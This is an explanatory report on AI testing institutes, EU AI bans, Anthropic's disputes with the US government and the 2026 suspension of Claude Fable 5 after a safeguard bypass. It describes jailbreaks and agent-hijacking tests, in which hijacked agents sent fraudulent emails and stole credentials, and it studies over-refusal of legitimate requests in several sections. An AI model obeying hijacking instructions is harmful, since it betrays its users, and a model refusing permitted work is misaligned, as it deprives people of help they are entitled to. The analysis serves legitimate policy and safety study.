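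The European Union's legislators have banned some uses outright. Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, gives examples of each:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerable people, such as children or the elderly;
- social scoring, such as using ethnic origin to estimate who will commit benefit fraud;
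- predicting that somebody will commit a crime from a personality profile alone;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build a recognition database;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement.

Most of these bans depend on where and why somebody uses AI. A call centre may not use AI to watch its staff through webcams for signs of anger, but the ban on inferring emotions has an exception for medical and safety purposes. Police may still identify people in real time in narrowly defined situations, where a substantial public interest makes it strictly necessary.

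*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes two further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Some general-purpose image generators also fall under these bans. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company may not sell a system that foreseeably produces such material unless it has adequate safeguards. Using a badly protected system for a lawful purpose does not break the ban.

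In Britain, existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use. Ministers have new powers to extend rules on illegal content to chatbots not previously covered, according to the exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief.

Developers can be stricter than the law. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using its Claude models. Large customers can negotiate their own terms with a developer, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

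### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to control them, though later ones might be. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, even where it was still legal.

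Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced both limits through its contract and safeguards built into Claude. More than 100 Google workers asked the company for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models.

The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, or to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company endangered it. The Pentagon chose the label, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

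A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. The court found that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly enforces limits on its own product is not a supply chain risk in the legal sense (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

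The litigation continues. In August another federal judge, Rita Lin, had ruled against the government in a parallel case, finding that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Her ruling was still in effect after the appeal decision. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

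CAISI does not appear in any of these accounts. The developer wanted to restrict uses and the government wanted to widen them, which is the reverse of what the institutes' critics fear. But a government that wants few limits on its own use of AI may still favour strict limits for everyone else.

### An outright ban

An institute could show that a use is dangerous and persuade legislators to ban it. Neither AISI nor CAISI can impose a ban itself, and even the EU AI Office cannot add to the list of banned uses in Article 5 of the AI Act. The two bans of 2026 needed a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

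Legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, as the reason for those bans. They did not cite any institute's test, and there is no public example of a legislature banning a use because of an institute's findings.

The institutes' choice of subjects makes such a ban less likely. Much of Article 5 is about how employers, police and public agencies treat people, but AISI no longer focuses on bias and CAISI concentrates on national security. Their main concerns are cyberattacks and weapons, which criminal law already covers, so a new ban on using AI for them would take little away from law-abiding users.

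### Delay or refusal of release

Holding back a model prevents its lawful uses as well as its dangerous ones. Neither institute can hold back a model on its own authority, and the American review, which can last up to 30 days, is formally voluntary. The Brennan Center doubted that 30 days would be enough for testers and developers to agree on how serious a weakness was and then fix it.

The US government has discouraged at least one plan to spread a useful AI tool. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos Preview with 50 organisations, which were using it to find and repair flaws in their software, and it wanted to add another 70. The White House opposed the expansion, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its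 existing users and the government. The article does not attribute the objection to any finding by CAISI.

The export controls on Anthropic also came from outside CAISI. A delay as short as the two-week wait for GPT-5.6 postpones every use without ruling any out. Limiting a model to trusted partners for a year would be a more serious restriction, because a small company without access could lose work to a competitor that had it.

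The DeepLearning.AI article argues that compulsory tests would slow American developers and could help them suppress open-source competitors. This is a reasonable concern about a licensing law but a weaker criticism of CAISI, whose testing agreements are voluntary.

### Safeguards that block too much

An institute can affect a model's safeguards without legal power. If it reports a way around them, the developer may tighten a filter, as OpenAI did when it retrained some of its filters after AISI's reports in 2025. A stricter filter may block more harmless requests. Governments may also press for changes, and the new filter on Claude Fable 5 is connected to the June 2026 suspension.

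Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that people send a model 1,000,000 requests and that 1,000 of these are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

- harmful requests stopped: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990;
- harmless requests stopped: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980.

About 95% of the blocked requests are harmless, or roughly 20 for every harmful one. The filter is rarely wrong about any single request, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so it still blocks many of them by mistake.

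Now suppose an institute reports that ten harmful requests got through, and the developer makes the filter stricter. The filter now catches 99.5% of harmful requests but blocks 3% of harmless ones. These figures are also invented.

| | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 995 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 19,980 | 29,970 |
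| Harmless share of all blocked requests | 95.3% | 96.8% |

The change blocks five more harmful requests and 9,990 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the five would have helped somebody spread a disease, because most people can rephrase a blocked question or find the answer elsewhere. It would not be worthwhile if all five were requests for insults. An institute that counted only the harmful requests getting through would record an improvement in both cases.

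**Over-blocking in biology.** In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate biological research. They wrote 141 requests about protein design in sets of three. Each set applied the same task to different targets, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. They put every request to 19 models five times and used other AI models to judge the answers. Overall, the models refused about 20% of the requests with harmless targets, and three models refused more than half of them.

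Models that refused more requests were not always better at recognising dangerous ones. Each model's score was its refusal rate for the most sensitive targets minus its rate for harmless ones, so a model that separated them perfectly would score 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the sensitive requests, which suggests that its extra refusals were mostly of harmless requests.

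A low refusal rate can also be a bad sign. In a separate set of requests that any model should refuse, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts.

The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wrote with automated research in mind, where one refusal can stop a series of steps. Their results apply to protein design, not everyday questions. Some models' refusal rates also changed greatly when the researchers reworded the short instruction that opened each conversation.

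**Over-blocking on other subjects.** How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in older sets of harmless questions, but between 15% and 45% in a newer set. Developers have had longer to correct the mistakes that the older sets reveal. The questions in all these sets look more dangerous than they are, so the refusal rates are probably well above those in ordinary use.

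Jordan also found that on one difficult set, the provider's separate filter caused about 74% of Claude Opus 5's refusals. The model itself might have answered many of those questions. A separate filter is probably easier to change quickly than the model, so it is a likely place for over-blocking to grow after an institute reports a weakness.

Neither study connects any refusals with an institute's work. To test for a connection, someone would have to send a model the same harmless requests just before and just after a change that an institute had prompted. Developers could easily do this, as could an institute that retests a repaired model, but no such comparison is public.

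In the European Union, the law may now encourage over-blocking more strongly than any institute does. A company selling an image generator must have safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the banned material. The regulation still allows medical images and unrealistic artistic nudes, but a cautious company may block those too. An institute's published research could influence what counts as the state of the art, and so have some legal effect even if the institute has no powers of its own.

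### Reports and standards that buyers follow

Buyers may follow an institute's advice even when the law doesn't require it. A hospital might reject a model that CAISI had criticised, or an insurer might require its customers to follow a CAISI standard. CAISI's two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are a good place to look for this effect, because CAISI named the products and published their weaknesses.

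The table combines figures from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| Main American models compared | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 |
| Benchmarks | 19 | 9 |
| Capability | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | About eight months behind the frontier |
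| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions | Not reported |
| Jailbreaks | Answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Not reported |

The security figures for 2025 are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In the hijacking test, CAISI used the models as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. In this simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and stole login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*,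 notes that CAISI ran the downloaded models itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore do not show how that service treats customers' data.

For the 2026 evaluation, CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of hacking tasks and DeepSeek solved 32%, but both solved 96% of the problems in one mathematics competition.

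CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick only those on which DeepSeek did badly. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models only two months old. A buyer who read only DeepSeek's report would have overestimated the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further than the evidence in 2025 when he said CAISI's results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. A buyer who took Lutnick's advice would also have avoided French and Canadian models.

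No published figures show that either evaluation changed what people bought, and neither NIST announcement mentions a ban or a purchasing rule. Budd defended CAISI's reports as a help to American businesses but did not name a business that had avoided a Chinese model because of them. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned", so the evaluation may mainly have reinforced existing opinions. A fair study would compare the change in downloads and contracts after each evaluation with the change for similar Chinese models that CAISI had not tested.

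Even a large effect on sales would limit people's choice of supplier more than what they could do with AI. A company that avoids DeepSeek can usually write the same software with another model, though it may have to pay more. The 2026 evaluation could even have helped DeepSeek, since it reported that V4 Pro was often cheaper than the closest American alternative. Publishing that comparison counts in favour of CAISI's independence, because an agency that only wanted to promote American products would have had a reason to leave it out.

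### Could testing widen the use of AI?

Replying for Kyle in July 2025, Feryal Clark also argued that good regulation could "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". The same argument applies to testing. A hospital that cannot judge a model's security may decide not to use it, but a credible evaluation could give it the confidence to start. A developer might also release a model more widely once testers had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

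The dispute with the Pentagon suggests where independent testing would help. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because current models were unreliable. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but it had not accepted. If tests showed that a later model was reliable enough, that part of his objection would be resolved. Tests could not resolve his objection to mass surveillance, because a more accurate system for tracking people would be no more acceptable to him.

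Testing could also reduce over-blocking if institutes counted refusals of harmless requests alongside successful jailbreaks. Developers would then have a reason to make filters more accurate instead of just stricter. Results from Weidener and colleagues suggest that this is possible. Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful request in their control set, yet was the best of the 19 models at telling sensitive research from harmless research.

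The evidence that testing increases adoption is as weak as the evidence that it restricts use. Clark gave no example of a buyer who had adopted a model because an institute had tested it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000% in 2025 when CAISI published its first evaluation of them, so many people downloaded them without waiting for a government's assessment. Hospitals and banks may be more cautious than people who download a free model, but finding out would require a survey of why they accept or reject AI products.

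## What happened when the US government suspended two Anthropic models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had shared its earlier Mythos model. By the night of 12 June both models were offline worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

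### Before the shutdown

Fable 5 depended heavily on filters that Anthropic calls classifiers. When a classifier detects a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than at any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks when the classifiers were on. Without them, the underlying model was the best at hacking that the company had evaluated.

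The US government, AISI and several private organisations helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities at once, but warns that somebody probably would eventually. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

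Officials already distrusted Anthropic for reasons beyond its dispute with the Pentagon. The administration had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

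### From Amazon's report to the letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

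Accounts of the Friday differ. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly". Anthropic's side said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat.

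A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Most of these sources are anonymous, and each side had a reputation to protect. But by both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company kept the model online while it argued.

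Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 p.m. The company now needed a government licence to let any foreign national use either model, and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can use these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

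American export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, but Lutnick's letter still covered many people living in the country, including some Anthropic employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could shut out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

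Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so American citizens lost both models under an order that did not restrict them. A guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that the order could also apply to the many people who use a model through another company's product, such as a coding tool or a sales program.

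### The return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Transformer, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Amodei stayed out of the talks with the department, and people familiar with the talks said this reduced friction.

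On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

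Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was striking because Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing, only four weeks earlier. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

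By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier in close cooperation with the government. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, a more precise figure than the one in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

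### Did the Commerce Department have the power to do this?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that concern. But the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, and the firm knew of no precedent for using the provision so broadly.

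The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the act's requirements for interagency consultation and public notice (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the government did not need one for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026).

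Lawyers disagreed most about whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Companies had taken BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds that a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code.

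According to the essay, the department might reply that access could be almost as good as a copy, because a foreign company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a rival on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this is unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

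Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case on other grounds, because an answer containing information needed to build controlled hacking tools might itself count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign access would then be defensible only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers, a factual question the two sides disputed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* made a simpler case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are meant to cover. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

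Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic controls. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions, and no court settled the matter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

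The department can therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, as there is no ruling against doing so. Kessler indicated this in July, when a congressman asked him what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### CAISI's part

Kessler gave the only detailed public account from the Commerce Department. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. This could mean that CAISI found the danger and BIS acted on it, but Kessler did not say whether CAISI had recommended the order or what it had found.

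Other accounts make that reading unlikely. Transformer described CAISI as "only peripherally involved". CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic, while more senior people fought over the decision. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wrote that the order did not follow from a systematic evaluation, and that the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in earlier safety tests. The NSA may have provided the government's technical support instead. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official said the agency had verified Amazon's findings.

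CAISI tested the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had considered too weak to let foreigners use the models. The two judgements are compatible, because strong safeguards may still have a gap, and a politician may decide that even a small gap is too dangerous. But voters would want to know that the testers and the Secretary had seen the risk so differently.

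The only source for the praise is Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reporting it. CAISI was under orders not to publish its reviews at the time, and it has released no results for Fable 5. In his announcement on X, as CyberScoop quotes it, Lutnick credited two weeks of close work with Anthropic and did not mention CAISI.

The restriction came from an export-control office under a cabinet secretary, not from CAISI, the testing institute. CAISI's favourable results may have helped bring the models back, but nobody in government has said so.

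### Was the shutdown justified?

The best argument for acting quickly came from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said the abilities of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, then offered a model with the same abilities to hundreds of millions of people behind filters it admitted were imperfect. Amazon's report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. A shutdown can be reversed in a day, but a successful attack on a bank or a power company can do lasting damage.

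Anthropic replied that this finding was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used any of them instead.

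The company ran these tests on its own product, but outside specialists reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on international export controls, read Amazon's research after Anthropic gave it to her and concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work. Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and a model that refuses to help leaves them slower than their attackers. Dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

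No developer knows how to rule jailbreaks out, so if officials said they were worried about the next jailbreak rather than this one, the same concern would apply to every powerful model. Anthropic said such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level Mythos had set. That would explain why the government singled out Anthropic, but not why a report of abilities that those other models shared should have triggered the order.

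The charge of recklessness is only partly fair. Anthropic was slow to recognise how a government that already distrusted it would react to a reported bypass, and it could have suspended Fable 5 for a few days while both sides studied the evidence. But a company can hardly retrain and test a safeguard in 90 minutes. In practice, officials were demanding that Anthropic withdraw the product, and by the company's account they did so without showing it their evidence.

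Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be necessary, questioned whether these were based on "objective national security concerns". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, pointed out that the same office was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. None of this proves a political motive, and the NSA's reported concerns predate the jailbreak, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the government has not published its reasons.

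The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to make use of it;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparisons are right. A scale drafted by the industry will not bind a Commerce Secretary, but CAISI's testers could use it to tell the Secretary how a new jailbreak compares with earlier ones.

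### The effect on users

The export controls lasted 18 days, and the new filter remained after they ended. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a figure. A programmer who triggers it gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, so the result is usually weaker help rather than a refusal. Security workers had already complained on launch day that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive tasks, and the new filter probably made that worse.

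Such refusals can matter in an emergency. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The senators do not say which American models refused, so their letter doesn't show that Fable 5's new filter was responsible.

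No law banned any use of Fable 5, and no published order required Anthropic to change its filter. The company made the change while it needed the Commerce Department's permission to resume selling its product. On 3 August the senators, who accepted that the security concerns might have been real, asked the administration what legal authority it had to request changes to a model under the threat of export controls, and how it recorded such requests. Customers who now get worse answers to harmless questions have no public document to challenge.

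Developers can later loosen their filters, as Anthropic did in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%, so that Fable 5 could again help people interpret laboratory results or study for a course. In June the company had also promised to make the hacking filter more accurate, but the 85% reduction applies only to biology questions.

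## What would change if the institutes were set up by law?

When the US government suspended Fable 5, it had no law written for the purpose and relied on export controls. An act setting up an institute would resolve the complaint that nobody authorised it, and would stop a president or minister from closing it or rewriting its duties without the legislature's consent. But many supporters of legislation also want officials to have the power to test models without the developer's agreement and to block dangerous ones. An institute with those powers would need much tighter democratic control than one that only gives advice.

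Congress could authorise CAISI without giving anyone power over developers. Two bills from 2026 would do this, while the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would let officials block a model. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Bills that keep testing voluntary

Todd Young and three other senators, from both parties, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in February. It would give NIST 90 days to set up a centre to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The centre would use information that is public or that companies volunteer.

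Some of its duties would restore what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left out in 2025. The centre would work on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, and at least once a quarter NIST would consult a consortium that includes universities and civil society. A later Commerce Secretary might neglect these duties but could not remove them.

The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a role closer to its present one. The centre would evaluate models from the United States and rival countries, and make voluntary agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 specialists at salaries as high as the Vice President's.

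The same bill addresses some of the problems CAISI had in 2026. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency work on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The director would also decide whether to publish an evaluation, so an order to stop publishing, like the one in June, would be harder to defend. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a White House that wanted to suppress a report could press for a more compliant director.

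Both bills would protect companies that cooperate. The Senate bill would let a company decide which of its material is confidential, and only the company and the centre could see that material. Read literally, this would stop the centre from showing it to the NSA, even if the material revealed a danger. The House bill would bar every level of government from regulating a developer's related activities on the basis of what the developer tells the centre. Companies would have less reason to hide their problems, but a regulator that learned of a failed safeguard from such a disclosure would have to prove the failure with other evidence.

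### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, five times the figure in the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would also have overridden many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

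Seven weeks later they introduced its rules for developers as a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. The heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

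Each of these companies would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

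The assessor, a private firm chosen by the developer, would be the first to weigh expected benefits against possible deaths, which is a judgement about values. But the bill gives the assessor reasons to be strict. It must show that it is independent of the industry, and it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be too dangerous. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether assessors were independent in practice.

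The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office does not mention CAISI.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A centre in NIST, with public or volunteered information | A centre in NIST, under voluntary agreements | Licensed private assessors |
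| Who can block a model | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Appeal | Not needed | Not needed | Hearing in the department, then federal courts |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly, on the consortium's contributions | Yearly, on budget, goals, staffing and new AI capabilities | Each emergency order within 3 days, and a report every six months |
| Power to limit uses of AI | No | No | Yes, in an emergency order |
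| Progress | Referred to a Senate committee in February 2026 | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |

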